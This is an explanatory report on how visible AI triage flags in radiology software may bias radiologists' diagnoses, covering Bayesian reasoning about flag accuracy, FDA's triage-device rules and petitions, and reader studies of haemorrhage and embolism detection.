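# How visible AI triage flags affect the radiologist's reading

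## How a visible triage flag could change a diagnosis

Radiology triage software analyses medical images for signs of an urgent condition and moves suspicious examinations up the queue so radiologists read them sooner. The review *Artificial Intelligence Across the Radiology Workflow* lists head CT, chest X-rays, CT scans of the lung arteries and stroke imaging among the software's uses. US regulators put these programs in a separate device class called triage-and-notification software (CADt). They clear them to sort examinations or notify clinicians, but not to aid diagnosis.

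When triage software suspects an urgent finding, it usually flags the scan with a visible mark, pop-up or alert. The person who sees the flag is often the radiologist about to interpret the images, so a flag meant for sorting scans could also affect the diagnosis. A correct flag could draw attention to something a tired reader would have missed. An incorrect one could lead the reader to report a disease that isn't there, and the absence of a flag could make the reader less careful with a scan that needed care. Many of the figures that hospitals can easily collect don't show how often these effects occur or whether hiding or delaying the flag makes a difference.

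### From the scanner to the signed report

Suppose a patient arrives in an emergency department after a fall. The physician suspects an intracranial haemorrhage (bleeding inside the skull) and orders a CT scan of the head. The scanner sends the images to the hospital's archive, and a copy goes automatically to the triage software. The scan also joins the worklist, the queue of examinations waiting for a radiologist. In the emergency department studied in *The impact on clinical outcomes after 1 year of implementation*, radiologists used to read scans in order of arrival. After the hospital installed Aidoc's software, notifications of suspected bleeds appeared on their workstations, and they could read scans in order of urgency instead.

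Triage products differ in what they show the radiologist. A screenshot in *Implementation of Machine Learning Software on the Radiology Worklist* shows Aidoc's widget, a small window that lists the scans flagged for haemorrhage, displays selected images from each, and can sound an alert. *Human-AI Collaboration in Radiology* (Goldsmith-Pinkham, Tan and Zentefis, 2026) describes a fuller display for pulmonary embolism, a clot blocking an artery in the lungs. A flagged scan moves to the top of the queue with a bright orange alert, and the radiologist sees a preview of the key image with a heat map (a colour overlay) on the suspicious region. If the software finds nothing, the scan keeps its place in the queue and carries a grey indicator.

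The grey indicator probably matters more than it looks. Where only positive scans get a mark, an unmarked scan might be one that the software has cleared or one that it hasn't processed yet, and a cautious radiologist can't lean on it much. A sign for "nothing found" removes that ambiguity. (Position is a cue too: a radiologist who knows how the queue works can guess why a scan is at the top, even with no mark on it.)

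Then the radiologist scrolls through the images, dictates a report and signs it. In a teaching hospital, a trainee (a resident) may write a preliminary report for a senior radiologist (the attending) to check and sign. The flag can appear at any point in this process. For the median radiologist in the data of Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues, the alert came after the radiologist had opened the case 99.7% of the time, too late to change when the case was read. In the haemorrhage data in *Implementation of Machine Learning Software on the Radiology Worklist*, radiologists opened flagged emergency scans only slightly sooner than unflagged ones, after medians of 14 and 16 minutes. For outpatient scans, the medians were 35 and 326 minutes. So the software can leave a department's reading order almost unchanged while its radiologists still see every flag.

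### Automation bias, anchoring and false reassurance

Automation bias means giving a machine's output more weight than its accuracy warrants, so that the user repeats its errors. A radiologist can doubt the software, know its failure rate, and still rely on it slightly too much. Some definitions are stronger and would exclude this case. *Stuck on Suggestions* (Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues, 2026), for example, describes automation bias as a tendency to regard automated suggestions as infallible.

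Anchoring means adjusting too little from a first piece of information, here a flag that the radiologist sees before judging the images. A flag that appears after the radiologist has formed an opinion can't have anchored that opinion, but the radiologist may still defer to it too readily, which is automation bias.

When a scan has no flag, false reassurance can lead the reader to search less thoroughly or dismiss a faint finding. According to *Artificial intelligence, bias and clinical safety*, clinicians who accept an automated system's guidance may stop looking for confirming evidence, and this effect is reportedly strongest when the system classifies the case as normal.

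These habits can lead to two kinds of mistake. In a commission error, the reader reports an absent finding because the software flagged it. In an omission error, the reader misses a real finding because the software did not flag it. To see where each can arise, suppose that 100 of 1,000 head CT scans contain a bleed, a prevalence of 10%. Suppose also that the software has a sensitivity of 90% (it flags 90% of the scans with a bleed) and a specificity of 95% (it leaves 95% of the scans without a bleed unflagged).

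| Software output | Truth | Scans per 1,000 | What the output can do to the reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flag | Bleed | 90 | Rescue a bleed the reader would have missed |
| Flag | No bleed | 45 | Cause a commission error |
| No flag | Bleed | 10 | Cause an omission error |
| No flag | No bleed | 855 | Help the reader drop a false suspicion |

The software could cause harm only on the 55 scans it got wrong. False flags outnumber missed bleeds by more than four to one, although a missed bleed will usually harm the patient more. Both definitions require that the software caused the radiologist's mistake. Radiologists overcall and miss bleeds without any software, so a mistake on one of those 55 scans wasn't necessarily caused by it.

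### When following the flag is rational

The software in this example flags 135 scans, of which 90 contain a bleed. Its positive predictive value, the share of flags that are correct, is therefore 67%. Of the 865 scans without a flag, 10 contain a bleed, or 1.2%. Before the software ran, every scan had a 10% chance of containing one. A radiologist who pays more attention to the flagged scans is therefore responding sensibly to a real difference in risk.

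The same calculation is easier to extend using odds. A prevalence of 10% means odds of 1 to 9. The software flags 90% of scans with a bleed and 5% of scans without one, so the likelihood ratio of a flag is 90% divided by 5%, or 18. Multiplying the odds by 18 gives 2 to 1, or the same 67%. The software leaves 10% of scans with a bleed and 95% of scans without one unflagged, so the ratio for a missing flag is 10% divided by 95%, about 0.105, and the odds fall to about 1 to 86.

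Predictive values depend heavily on how common bleeds are in a given setting. If one scan in 50 contained a bleed, the same software would produce 67 flags per 1,000 scans, and only 18 would be right. Small changes in specificity also matter. In *Systematic Review of Artificial Intelligence for Abnormality Detection in High-volume Neuroimaging*, Agarwal, Wood and colleagues (2023) pooled ten studies of haemorrhage software and found 90% sensitivity and 90% specificity. At 10% prevalence, which they took as typical of routine British practice, half of all flags would be wrong. In a hospital test reported in *Diagnostic Accuracy and Performance Analysis of a Scanner-Integrated Artificial Intelligence Model*, about 12% of scans had a bleed, sensitivity and specificity were both at least 90%, and 56.7% of the flags were correct.

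The radiologist also looks at the images. *Real world validation of an AI-based CT hemorrhage detection tool* reports that general radiologists detect haemorrhage with a sensitivity of 88% and a specificity of 98%, which serves as a rough estimate of the radiologist's accuracy here. If the radiologist and the software make their mistakes independently, the two pieces of evidence combine by multiplication, and the chance of a bleed is as follows.

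| | Radiologist alone | With a flag | Without a flag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Radiologist sees a bleed | 83% | 99% | 34% |
| Radiologist sees no bleed | 1.3% | 20% | 0.1% |

A flagged scan that looks clean to the radiologist still has a one-in-five chance of containing a bleed, so the radiologist is right to take a second look. Someone who saw the radiologist change a report after that second look might call it automation bias, but given these numbers, they would usually be wrong.

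The table behind the 34% reduces the radiologist's reading to a yes or no of average reliability, but real findings range from unmistakable to barely visible. A radiologist should therefore not drop an obvious bleed just because the software failed to flag it. Likewise, a radiologist who opens the heat map and recognises the highlighted spot as a harmless calcification has learned more than that they see no bleed. They also know why the software produced the flag, so the flag is now much weaker evidence of a bleed.

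### When both are fooled by the same thing

The multiplication works only if the radiologist and the software err for unrelated reasons. *A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration* (Amin, Bennouna and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which a disease affects 0.1% of patients, and a physician and an AI system each detect 70% of cases with a false positive rate of 1%. One positive opinion raises the probability of disease to only 6.5%, but two independent positive opinions raise it to 83.1%. If the AI system mainly summarises evidence the physician already has, such as the same X-ray image, its opinion may add almost nothing, however accurate it is on its own.

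Of the 900 head scans without a bleed, the radiologist would wrongly call 18 positive. If the software's errors were independent of the radiologist's, only about one of those 18 would also carry a false flag, which is why a scan that both call positive has a 99% chance of a bleed. But if the patient moved during all 18 scans, and the resulting streaks looked like blood to the radiologist and also triggered the software, the scans that both call positive would include about 79 real bleeds and 18 false ones. The true probability of a bleed would then be about 81%, no better than with the radiologist's opinion alone, but a radiologist who counted the flag as an independent second opinion would believe it was 99%. Amin and colleagues call this mistake correlation neglect.

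For brain bleeds, the 18 shared false alarms above are a worst case if radiologists can easily recognise what triggers a false flag. In *A retrospective audit of an artificial intelligence software*, motion artefacts were the most common cause of false flags in a British teleradiology company's records, accounting for 21 of 69. Calcifications and similar dense spots explained nearly half of the 88 false positives in *Deep learning algorithm in detecting intracranial hemorrhages on emergency computed tomographies*. In *Performance of AI vs radiology residents in the detection of intracranial hemorrhage*, Pedrini, Chrysostomou and colleagues (2026) traced 101 false flags mostly to thickened membranes around the brain, dense tumours, artefacts, calcifications and blood vessels, and they argue that radiologists recognise these easily.

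Bleeds missed by both the radiologist and the software look like the bigger problem. Pedrini and colleagues ran Aidoc's software on 2,153 emergency head scans in Geneva and hid the results from the radiologists. The residents missed 12 of 331 bleeds, and the software missed 53, or 16%. If their errors had been independent, the software should have missed about 2 of the residents' 12, but it missed 6. Twelve is a small number, but chance alone would produce an overlap that large less than once in a hundred times. Presumably, small bleeds are hard for both residents and software to detect. When a resident had found nothing, the absence of a flag cut the remaining risk of a bleed by about half, rather than the roughly five-sixths expected if the errors were independent.

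Amin and colleagues show that, for common ways of scoring errors, the benefit of showing someone an AI output equals the most a perfect user could gain from it, given what they already know, minus a penalty for using it imperfectly. When the AI's evidence overlaps heavily with the person's, the possible gain is small, and a modest penalty is enough for an informative output to leave the person worse off than with no AI.

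Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026), in *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, turn the same idea into something measurable. They describe a reader's belief after seeing both sources as

log-odds of disease = *b* × (log likelihood ratio of the AI output) + *d* × (log-odds from the reader's own look)

An ideal reader has *b* and *d* both equal to 1, and works out the likelihood ratio given what they have already seen in the image. A reader shows automation bias if *b* is greater than *d*, and automation neglect if *b* is less than *d*. Ignoring the overlap between the two sources is a separate mistake that can occur alongside either.

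In their experiment, 227 radiologists read chest X-rays with and without the AI system's probabilities. In the best-fitting model, *b* was 0.26, *d* was 0.88, and readers treated the AI's opinion as independent of their own. So these radiologists gave the AI too little weight on average, yet it still made their readings worse in some cases, mainly when its probability was in the middle range. It is unclear how far this applies to triage, because a flag is either present or absent and shows no intermediate values. But the result is a reason not to assume that a flag can do harm only through automation bias.

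### A lower threshold is not a sharper eye

A visible flag could change what radiologists report in two ways. It could affect their discrimination, which is their ability to tell scans with a bleed from scans without one, or their decision threshold, which is how much evidence they require before calling a scan positive. A radiologist who lowers the threshold reports more real bleeds but also more false ones, without getting better at telling them apart.

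Software has thresholds too, and a more lenient one detects more bleeds but raises more false alarms. Agarwal, Wood and colleagues report results for a Qure.ai program on 491 head scans, 205 of which had a bleed. At a lenient setting, the program detected 194 of the bleeds and wrongly flagged 83 clean scans. At a strict setting, it detected 168 and wrongly flagged 30. The lenient setting therefore detected 26 more bleeds and raised 53 more false alarms. The program's area under the curve was 0.942 regardless of the setting. This standard measure of discrimination is the chance that the program scores a random scan with a bleed above a random scan without one.

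The right threshold for calling a case positive depends on how bad each kind of error is. In the model of Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues, a radiologist calls a case positive when the odds of disease exceed the weight given to a false positive divided by the weight given to a false negative. If missing a bleed is nine times as bad as a false alarm, the threshold is odds of 1 to 9, or a probability of 10%. A flag can raise the radiologist's estimate of the probability of disease, as evidence should. It can also lower the threshold by making a missed bleed seem worse, because a miss could look a lot worse in court if there is a record that the software flagged it. Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues mention liability as one possible reason why radiologists come to agree with the software more over time.

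Lowering the threshold may be good for patients if hospitals were missing too many bleeds before. But a study that counts only the extra bleeds found can't distinguish a lower threshold from better discrimination. To do that, it has to report both sensitivity and specificity, or measure performance across the whole range of thresholds.

### What would count as evidence of bias

If a flag biased a reading, the radiologist would have concluded something different without it. Testing for this requires readings of the same or comparable cases with and without the flag. Researchers must then score both sets of readings against a reference standard (the diagnosis taken as true) that does not depend on the flag.

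Researchers usually test this with a reader study, in which radiologists interpret a fixed set of cases under controlled conditions. In one arm of their experiment, Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues had each radiologist read the same 60 patients' cases with and without AI predictions and with and without clinical history, in sessions at least two weeks apart so that their memory of the cases would fade. Five experienced chest radiologists who were not participants supplied the reference standard.

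Rosbach and colleagues used a similar design in pathology. They asked 28 experts to estimate the percentage of tumour cells in tissue images, first unaided and then with AI estimates two weeks later. In about 7% of the aided assessments, an expert who had been right the first time switched to a wrong answer after seeing wrong advice. This rate measures commission directly, but it probably overstates the AI's influence somewhat, because some experts would have changed a borderline answer on a second reading anyway. An additional group that read the images twice without AI would show how many.

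Studies of omission errors need a comparison without any software, because people also miss things on their own and only the additional misses can be blamed on a missing alert. *Automation bias in electronic prescribing* included this comparison and found that when the prescribing software failed to give an alert it should have given, participants missed 28.7% more prescribing errors than they did with no software.

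Hospital data tend to go wrong in the reference standard. Suppose researchers take the signed report as the truth, but the radiologists who signed the reports had seen the flags. In the 1,000-scan example, suppose they correctly report all 90 flagged bleeds and wrongly accept 10 of the 45 false flags. Those ten commission errors would then count as correct flags, so the software would appear to be right in 100 of 135 cases, a positive predictive value of 74% when the true value is 67%. Agarwal, Wood and colleagues excluded one study from their pooled estimate because the AI output had informed its reference standard. The Geneva study avoided that problem by hiding the output, but it has a milder one. Its reference standard was the attending's report, written while checking the resident's, so a scan with a bleed that both missed could count as clean.

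How often radiologists agree with the software is the easiest figure for hospitals to produce, but it is very weak evidence about bias. In the example, a perfect radiologist who never looked at the flags would agree with 67% of positive flags and 98.8% of negative results, while one who accepted every result would agree with all of them and make 55 mistakes. Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues found that radiologists agreed with 84% of positive flags and 97% of negative results, and they take the gap to mean that radiologists accept negative results more readily. That may be true, but some gap would appear even without this tendency whenever a program's positive results are less reliable than its negative ones.

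Trends in agreement are no easier to interpret. In the same data, radiologists rejected about 30% of positive flags in the first year and 12% by the second. According to the paper, they may have learned from patients' outcomes that the flags were usually right, or they may have stopped checking. Radiologists can also agree more with an AI without becoming more accurate. In the X-ray experiment, showing them the AI's predictions narrowed the gap between their probabilities and the AI's by 18.3% but did not improve their average accuracy.

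Asking the radiologists does not help much either. In the survey at the end of that experiment, only 13% thought the AI was unlikely to be helpful in clinical practice.

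## Stroke triage software and the US rule that it only sorts images

The US rule for triage software began with a single stroke product. In February 2018 the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) authorised ContaCT, a program from Viz.ai. It looks for signs of a large vessel occlusion, a blockage in one of the brain's main arteries and a common cause of stroke. It analyses CT angiograms of the brain, which are CT scans taken with an injected dye that makes the arteries visible. Doctors can sometimes remove or dissolve the clot, but brain tissue dies while the patient waits. In its decision summary, which Innolitics reproduces online, the FDA cited an estimate by Meretoja and colleagues that each minute saved before treatment gives a patient an average of 4.2 extra days of healthy life.

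### An alert for someone other than the radiologist

Without the software, the patient waits for a radiologist to read the scan and phone a neurovascular specialist, a doctor who treats the brain's blood vessels. ContaCT uses a copy of the scan to measure how far the dye has filled the large arteries, and if the filled stretch is shorter than a fixed threshold of 60 mm, it sends an alert to the specialist's phone. The specialist can preview compressed images there, but has to examine the full ones on a diagnostic workstation before deciding on care. When FDA announced the authorisation, it said the alert would go out while the first-line provider was doing the standard review of the images.

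FDA called ContaCT a "notification-only" tool and described in its decision summary how each kind of output could affect a patient. A correct alert brings the specialist in sooner. A false alert takes a little of the specialist's time, because they look at the images and disregard the alert. If the software misses a blockage, no alert goes out and the radiologist reads the scan as usual, "so there is no risk compared to standard of care for the patient."

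That last step only works if the radiologist reads the scan the same way whether or not the software has run. That was a reasonable assumption for ContaCT as FDA described it, because the alert went to somebody else. A specialist who phoned the radiologist to ask about a scan would still be passing the alert on, however. And the rule FDA based on ContaCT covers many other products, but doesn't require the alert to go to someone other than the person who makes the diagnosis.

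### What the rule requires

A new kind of medical device in the United States automatically falls into class III, the strictest class, unless FDA decides otherwise. Viz.ai asked FDA to put ContaCT in a lower class through a route for low- to moderate-risk devices with no predecessor on the market. FDA put it in class II, creating a new device type with its own regulation, 21 CFR 892.2080. Later makers could use an easier route, 510(k) premarket notification, in which they show FDA that their product is substantially equivalent to one already on the market.

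FDA's *Classification of the Radiological Computer Aided Triage and Notification Software* (2020) added the rule to the federal code. It defines the device as software that notifies "a designated list of clinicians" that time-sensitive images are ready for review. The device works in parallel with standard care, which remains the default for every case, and does not remove cases from the reading queue. It also does not mark, highlight or direct attention to a specific location in the original image.

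That definition allows a hospital to put the radiologist on the list of clinicians the software alerts. The software then still runs in parallel in the sense that every scan stays in the queue and a person reads it, but its output may influence that reading. FDA's argument about missed blockages must then also assume that a radiologist who is used to getting alerts searches just as hard when none arrives. The argument about false alerts changes as well, because "look at the images and disregard it" now describes the diagnosis itself.

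The ban on pointing to a location probably makes alerts less likely to draw the radiologist to one harmless spot, although an alert about a whole scan still gives them a reason to search longer. The ban applies to the original image, so it may still allow displays such as the pulmonary embolism alerts that put a heat map on a preview image. Those alerts often arrive after the radiologist has opened the scan.

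To sell such a device, the maker has to describe the algorithm, test the accuracy of the algorithm by itself (standalone testing), and show that it provides effective triage. FDA's example of effective triage is designated clinicians reviewing the prioritised images sooner. For its ContaCT submission, Viz.ai ran the software on 300 scans from two US sites, about half of them with a blockage, and compared its output with neuroradiologists' judgement. Sensitivity was 87.8% and specificity was 89.6%.

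Viz.ai could compare notification times only for the 85 scans whose radiology reports recorded when the radiologist had notified a specialist. The software had correctly identified a blockage in 44 of these. Radiologists took 58.7 minutes on average from scan to notification, compared with 7.3 minutes for the software, which was faster in 42 of the 44 cases. FDA accepted that this subset might be biased but thought a difference of 51 minutes was too large for bias to explain. That seems right, but the measurement stops when the alert goes out, so it doesn't show when a specialist would have opened the alert or how much sooner treatment would have begun.

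Viz.ai did no reader study because, according to the decision summary, the device has no diagnostic output other than the notification. The general rule doesn't require one either, so makers don't have to compare radiologists' diagnoses of the same scans with and without the flag. A product that got scans read sooner but made the readings slightly worse could still pass every test in the rule. The tests also wouldn't measure any improvement in the readings.

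### What FDA asks of software that marks images

FDA expects much more evidence about readers when software points to suspicious areas to help a clinician find them. On the same day as the triage order, FDA (2020) published a separate order on this detection software, which has its own regulation, 21 CFR 892.2070. The text archived in ETO AGORA, a collection of AI laws and policies, allows several test methods, including standalone tests and reader studies, but the results must show that the device improves reader performance. The online federal code, eCFR, has the same requirement for software that aids diagnosis.

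FDA's *Clinical Performance Assessment* (2022) gives guidance on how to run a reader study. If the software is meant as a second check, clinicians first read the images without it and then see its marks. If clinicians will see the marks from the start in practice, they do the unaided and aided readings in separate sessions at least four weeks apart. FDA recommends measuring performance across all decision thresholds and also reporting sensitivity and specificity, so that a lower threshold isn't mistaken for better discrimination.

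In the same guidance, FDA describes a "complex relationship" between the output and the clinician. Performance may depend on when the output appears, what the marks look like, how many there are, and whether the user knows what kinds of abnormality the software is designed to mark. Although the guidance expressly excludes triage software, timing, frequency and the user's knowledge matter just as much for a triage flag that a radiologist can see.

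FDA also treated the risk of wrong results differently for detection and triage software. According to AuntMinnie's *FDA moves to reclassify CAD software to class II*, when FDA proposed reclassifying detection software, it said makers could reduce the risk of false positives and false negatives by showing that readers perform better with the software. FDA listed incorrect results as a risk for triage software too, but relied on standalone tests and labelling to control it.

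Detection software is supposed to change the radiologist's reading, so its maker has to prove that it changes the reading for the better. The maker of triage software has to prove only what it claims, which is that the right people will look at the right scan sooner. But a flag can also have effects that its maker hasn't claimed.

### Can a label control an inference?

FDA anticipated this problem in its 2020 order, which listed five risks of triage software. The last was that someone would use the output for primary interpretation or as an adjunct to diagnosis. The order addressed all five risks in the same words, with "certain" validation activities and "certain" labelling information.

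Validation testing may keep poor software off the market and so reduce the number of wrong flags, but it doesn't affect how a radiologist interprets a flag once it appears. Labelling is the remaining way to influence that interpretation.

A label can plausibly control deliberate actions. A hospital that has read the label can forbid staff to act on an alert before a physician has interpreted the images. A radiologist who learns from the label that the maker never tested the software on the arteries at the back of the brain can disregard the lack of an alert there.

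Forbidding radiologists to draw inferences from an alert is difficult, and the rule makes it more difficult by requiring the labelling to report the accuracy of the algorithm behind the alert. If one scan in ten contains a blockage, ContaCT's published figures imply that the probability of a blockage is 48% after an alert and 1.5% without one. A radiologist who has read the label carefully therefore knows that the flag is fairly strong evidence, and also that they aren't supposed to use it as evidence. They can avoid citing the flag in a report, but it's much less clear that they can judge a faint narrowing in an artery as if they had never seen the flag.

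One argument for FDA's approach is that radiologists already work with many cues that could sway them. A request form that mentions sudden weakness on one side also raises the probability of a blockage, and good radiologists use that information. A flag might well improve their reading in the same way, but it would then be helping with the diagnosis, and a maker who wanted to claim that benefit would have to show it.

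A simple, direct test of the label would compare the diagnoses of three groups of radiologists reading the same scans, one with flags and the warning about intended use, one with flags but no warning, and one with no flags. The rule doesn't require such a test, and FDA's decision summary for ContaCT doesn't include one.

### The 2022 letter

Four years after authorising ContaCT, FDA wrote to health care providers that information from real-world use suggested they might not be aware of what the stroke software was for, despite its labels. The letter, *Intended Use of Imaging Software for Intracranial Large Vessel Occlusion* (11 April 2022), warned that patients could suffer misdiagnosis, injury or death if providers used the software for anything other than sorting scans.

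FDA told providers never to use the software in place of an imaging physician's interpretation. It also warned that a scan without a flag may still show a blockage, and that some products are not designed to check every artery in the brain. To address these risks, FDA reminded providers of the software's intended use and said it was working with manufacturers to keep providers informed.

The letter is weak evidence about radiologists. FDA gave no count of harmed patients, described no individual case and did not explain what the real-world information was. The letter also concerns stroke teams as much as radiologists. Neurologists and surgeons get these alerts on their phones, and they are better placed than radiologists to make the mistake FDA warned about most firmly, which is treating the alert as a substitute for the radiologist's reading. Relying slightly on the flag while still reading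 every scan in full is a different behavior, and the letter has no data on how often radiologists do it.

On 26 July 2023 FDA added a study to the letter without changing its recommendations. The study, *Real-World Performance of Large Vessel Occlusion Artificial Intelligence–Based Computer-Aided Triage and Notification* (Kunst, Gupta and colleagues, 2023), tested two cleared products on consecutive emergency stroke scans, one product at each of two stroke centres. The product at hospital B was probably ContaCT, because the maker's figures for it are identical to ContaCT's.

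| | Hospital A | Hospital B |
|---|---|---|
| Maker's sensitivity and specificity | 97% and 95.6% | 87.8% and 89.6% |
| Scans in the study | 704 | 642 |
| Scans with no software result | 79 | 20 |
| Specificity, internal carotid and first part of the middle cerebral artery | 91.9% | 97.9% |
| Sensitivity, same arteries | 85.3% | 90.7% |
| Sensitivity, adding the next branches of the middle cerebral artery | 68.5% | 76.4% |
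| Sensitivity, all the proximal arteries studied | 59.9% | 59.4% |

At hospital B, the software did better than advertised on the arteries at the top of the list. But across all the arteries Kunst and colleagues studied, both products missed about four in ten blockages.

How much a missing alert should reassure a reader therefore depends heavily on the suspected artery. At hospital B, a missing alert cut the odds of a blockage in the carotid or the first part of the middle cerebral artery to about a tenth of what they had been, but for all the arteries together it cut the odds only to about two-fifths, assuming specificity stayed about the same. A reader who has learned that the software rarely misses the big, obvious blockages could easily extend that trust to the smaller branches, where a missing alert is much weaker evidence against a blockage.

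The software gave no result for 11% of scans at hospital A and 3% at hospital B. ContaCT, for example, filters out scans that are incomplete or of poor technical quality. A specialist waiting for an alert may not be able to tell these scans from ones the software has cleared.

Kunst and colleagues measured the software's performance but did not directly study false reassurance. They used the original radiology reports as the reference standard, so the software's true sensitivity may be even lower if the radiologists had seen its results.

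### The petition to skip FDA's review

In October 2025 Harrison.ai, a radiology AI company, petitioned FDA to exempt some radiology AI software from 510(k) review. According to FDA's notice of the petition (FDA, 2025), the exemption would have covered triage software and three types of detection and diagnostic software. A triage maker would have needed at least one earlier clearance for a triage product, a plan for monitoring the new product after sale, and measures for transparency and training. Existing testing and labelling requirements would have stayed in force, but FDA would no longer have checked each product against them before sale.

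The law deems such a petition granted if FDA doesn't respond within 180 days. Harrison.ai submitted its petition on 22 October, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *FDA denies exemption request for radiology AI devices*, and FDA refused it on 1 April 2026, about three weeks before the deadline.

Harrison.ai argued that the review process keeps useful software from American patients. According to AuntMinnie's *Petition to U.S. FDA proposes alternative pathway for radiology AI*, the company said that makers often cut their products down for the US market because clearance is so burdensome. In *Closing the AI Innovation Gap* (2026), its response to the refusal, Harrison.ai cited a projected shortage of up to 42,000 radiologists by 2033. It also called for standalone studies to replace reader studies as the main evidence of safety and effectiveness, arguing that clinicians routinely verify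 what the AI recommends.

If FDA accepted that last proposal, it would judge detection software much as it now judges triage software. In comments on the petition, the American College of Radiology (2026) similarly suggested that if the rules ensured that users could interpret the images without the software, reader studies might matter less and standalone accuracy could take their place. Both arguments depend on the assumption that expertise protects a reader from being misled by the output, but the radiologists in the chest X-ray experiment by Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues were no more accurate on average with the AI's predictions than without them.

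The College took no firm position on the exemption, but its members worried that hospitals would have to check the software without being paid for the work, and that small practices would have to rely on the makers' claims. The College wanted makers of exempt products to take part in an independent national registry. It considered FDA's existing complaints database inadequate because radiologists who disagree with the software usually just write their own conclusion in the report without filing a complaint.

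This is also a reason not to infer much from the lack of casualty figures in FDA's stroke letter. If radiologists rarely report the errors they catch, they will hardly ever report the ones they accept, because they don't know those are errors.

The Radiological Society of North America opposed the exemption outright, calling it inadequate and potentially harmful. Carey reports in *FDA strikes down radiology AI 510(k) exemption arguments* that most of the other comments were hostile too. In its 16-page reply, FDA argued that one clearance doesn't show that a company can develop the next product well. The agency had put every submission under one product code on hold over several years, for reasons that included deficient performance testing or results, even though many of those makers already had an authorisation for similar software. Harrison.ai concluded from the same statistic that FDA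 should re-examine its demands for evidence, but the statistic alone doesn't show which of them is right.

The petition claimed that radiologists would readily detect any change in the software that affected safety, by looking at the images or through routine testing. FDA disagreed, replying that an individual patient's true diagnosis may be unknown until after the software's output has led to a wrong one. It gave the example of screening mammography, where a physician often can't distinguish a true alarm from a false one without a biopsy.

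That is hard to reconcile with FDA's reasoning in 2018, when it expected a specialist to look at a false stroke alert and disregard it. The two cases differ, since a blocked artery is often easier to see on a CT angiogram than a cancer is on a mammogram, and the mammography example fits detection and diagnostic software better than triage software. But the petition also covered triage software, and a small blockage in a distant branch can be hard to see.

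The refusal kept FDA's review in place but did not add a reader study to its requirements for triage software, and the agency has continued to clear new products. In November 2026, *FDA Clears Emerging AI Triage Software for Nine Findings on Abdominopelvic CT* (Hall, 2026) reported the clearance of a2z-Omni-Triage, whose nine findings include bowel perforation and a fractured tailbone. Software that checks for so many findings has many more chances to raise a false flag. If each of nine detectors had a specificity of 95% and they erred independently, 37% of scans with none of the nine findings would carry at least one flag.

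## An Alabama hospital that read first without the flags and then with them

Researchers at the University of Alabama at Birmingham have compared radiologists' readings with and without triage flags in three studies, although the FDA doesn't require such comparisons. In 2021 the university's radiology department ran Aidoc's triage software on CT scans, first hiding the results from the radiologists and then showing them. One study covers brain bleeds on head scans, another covers pulmonary embolism on scans ordered to look for it, and the third covers incidental pulmonary embolism, meaning clots found on chest and abdominal scans ordered for other reasons. The radiologists detected significantly more disease overall with the flags only in the study of incidental clots.

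### The same software, hidden and then shown

*Prospective Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence Triage of Intracranial Hemorrhage* (Savage, Tanwar and colleagues, 2024) describes the head scan study. The department installed the software before the study began. In phase 1, from 12 May to 30 June 2021, the software processed the scans, but the radiologists read them without its help. In phase 2, from 30 September to 4 December, a widget with a floating pop-up alerted them when the software flagged a possible bleed. According to AuntMinnie's *Does AI actually improve radiologists' diagnostic performance for ICH?*, 24 neuroradiologists or emergency radiologists took part in phase 1 and 25 in phase 2.

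The embolism studies also had an unaided phase followed by an aided one. Rothenberg, Abozeed and colleagues add, in the 2022 conference abstract *Prospective Clinical Evaluation of the Miss Rate of Unassisted and AI-Assisted Radiologists*, that the department trained all 41 radiologists who read scans for suspected embolism to review the software's results while evaluating images and writing reports. They were therefore using a triage product much as they would use detection software. The study is a fairly strong test of a visible flag because the department had told the radiologists to look at it.

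Because the software ran in both phases instead of being installed between them, the researchers knew which scans it had flagged in phase 1. They could check what radiologists wrote about those scans before they could see the flags.

The table converts the published percentages into numbers of scans, a few of which may be off by one.

| | Missed, flags hidden | Missed, flags shown | False positives, flags hidden | False positives, flags shown |
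|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brain bleeds | 10 of 735 | 15 of 1,368 | 7 of 2,981 | 35 of 4,870 |
| Suspected embolism | 9 of 73 | 10 of 163 | 3 of 430 | 4 of 860 |
| Incidental embolism | 4 of 20 | 2 of 52 | 1 of 1,447 | 4 of 3,130 |

### A misprint in the brain bleed results

The radiologists detected 98.6% of the bleeds with the flags hidden and 98.9% with the flags shown, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Specificity fell from 99.8% to 99.3% (P = .004). Chance alone would produce a difference this large about four times in a thousand. Because Savage and colleagues compared five measures of performance, they set the threshold for significance at .01 instead of the usual .05, and only the fall in specificity met it.

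Lower specificity means more false positives, so the positive predictive value should also have fallen, unless bleeds had become much more common. But in the study's abstract, the value rises from 99.0% to 99.7%.

These figures are incompatible. In phase 2, 1,368 of the 6,238 scans showed a bleed and 4,870 did not. With a sensitivity of 98.9%, the radiologists correctly reported 1,353 bleeds. With a specificity of 99.3%, they also reported about 34 that weren't there. About 97.5% of their positive reports were therefore right. A positive predictive value of 99.7% would require only 4 false positives, which would make the specificity 99.9%.

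Weissflog, Keller and colleagues (2025), in *Systematic review of commercial artificial intelligence tools for the detection*, give the radiologists' positive predictive value as 97.5%, which the arithmetic supports. The 99.7% in the hospital study's abstract was probably copied from the negative predictive value next to it, which was 99.7% in both phases. AuntMinnie and Diagnostic Imaging's *What a Prospective CT Study Reveals About Adjunctive AI for Triage* repeated the wrong figure. The review also contains an error, since it gives the software's accuracy as 99.2% when the sensitivity and specificity beside it imply about 93%.

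A bleed that a radiologist reported in phase 2 was slightly less likely to be real than one reported in phase 1. The published figures best fit 7 false positives in phase 1 and 35 in phase 2, so the rate among scans without a bleed roughly tripled, from 0.23% to 0.72%. At their phase 1 error rates, the radiologists would have reported about 11 false bleeds in phase 2 and missed about 19 real ones. Instead, they reported 35 and missed 15. Those 24 extra false alarms and perhaps four extra bleeds caught are roughly what one would expect if the flag made readers more inclined to report a bleed.

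### Errors that the researchers counted as correct

The flag almost certainly didn't cause those false positives, because Savage and colleagues accepted the report's diagnosis when the software agreed with it, so a positive report on a flagged scan was generally counted as correct. When the two disagreed, a neuroradiologist who knew neither result re-read the scan, and two senior radiologists settled any remaining dispute. The researchers also re-read a random 10% of the scans on which the report and the software agreed.

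A radiologist agrees with the software both when accepting a false flag and when missing a bleed because the software didn't flag it. Either error counts as a correct diagnosis unless the scan is in the 10% sample, so this method fails to detect about nine in ten of the mistakes that radiologists copy from the software.

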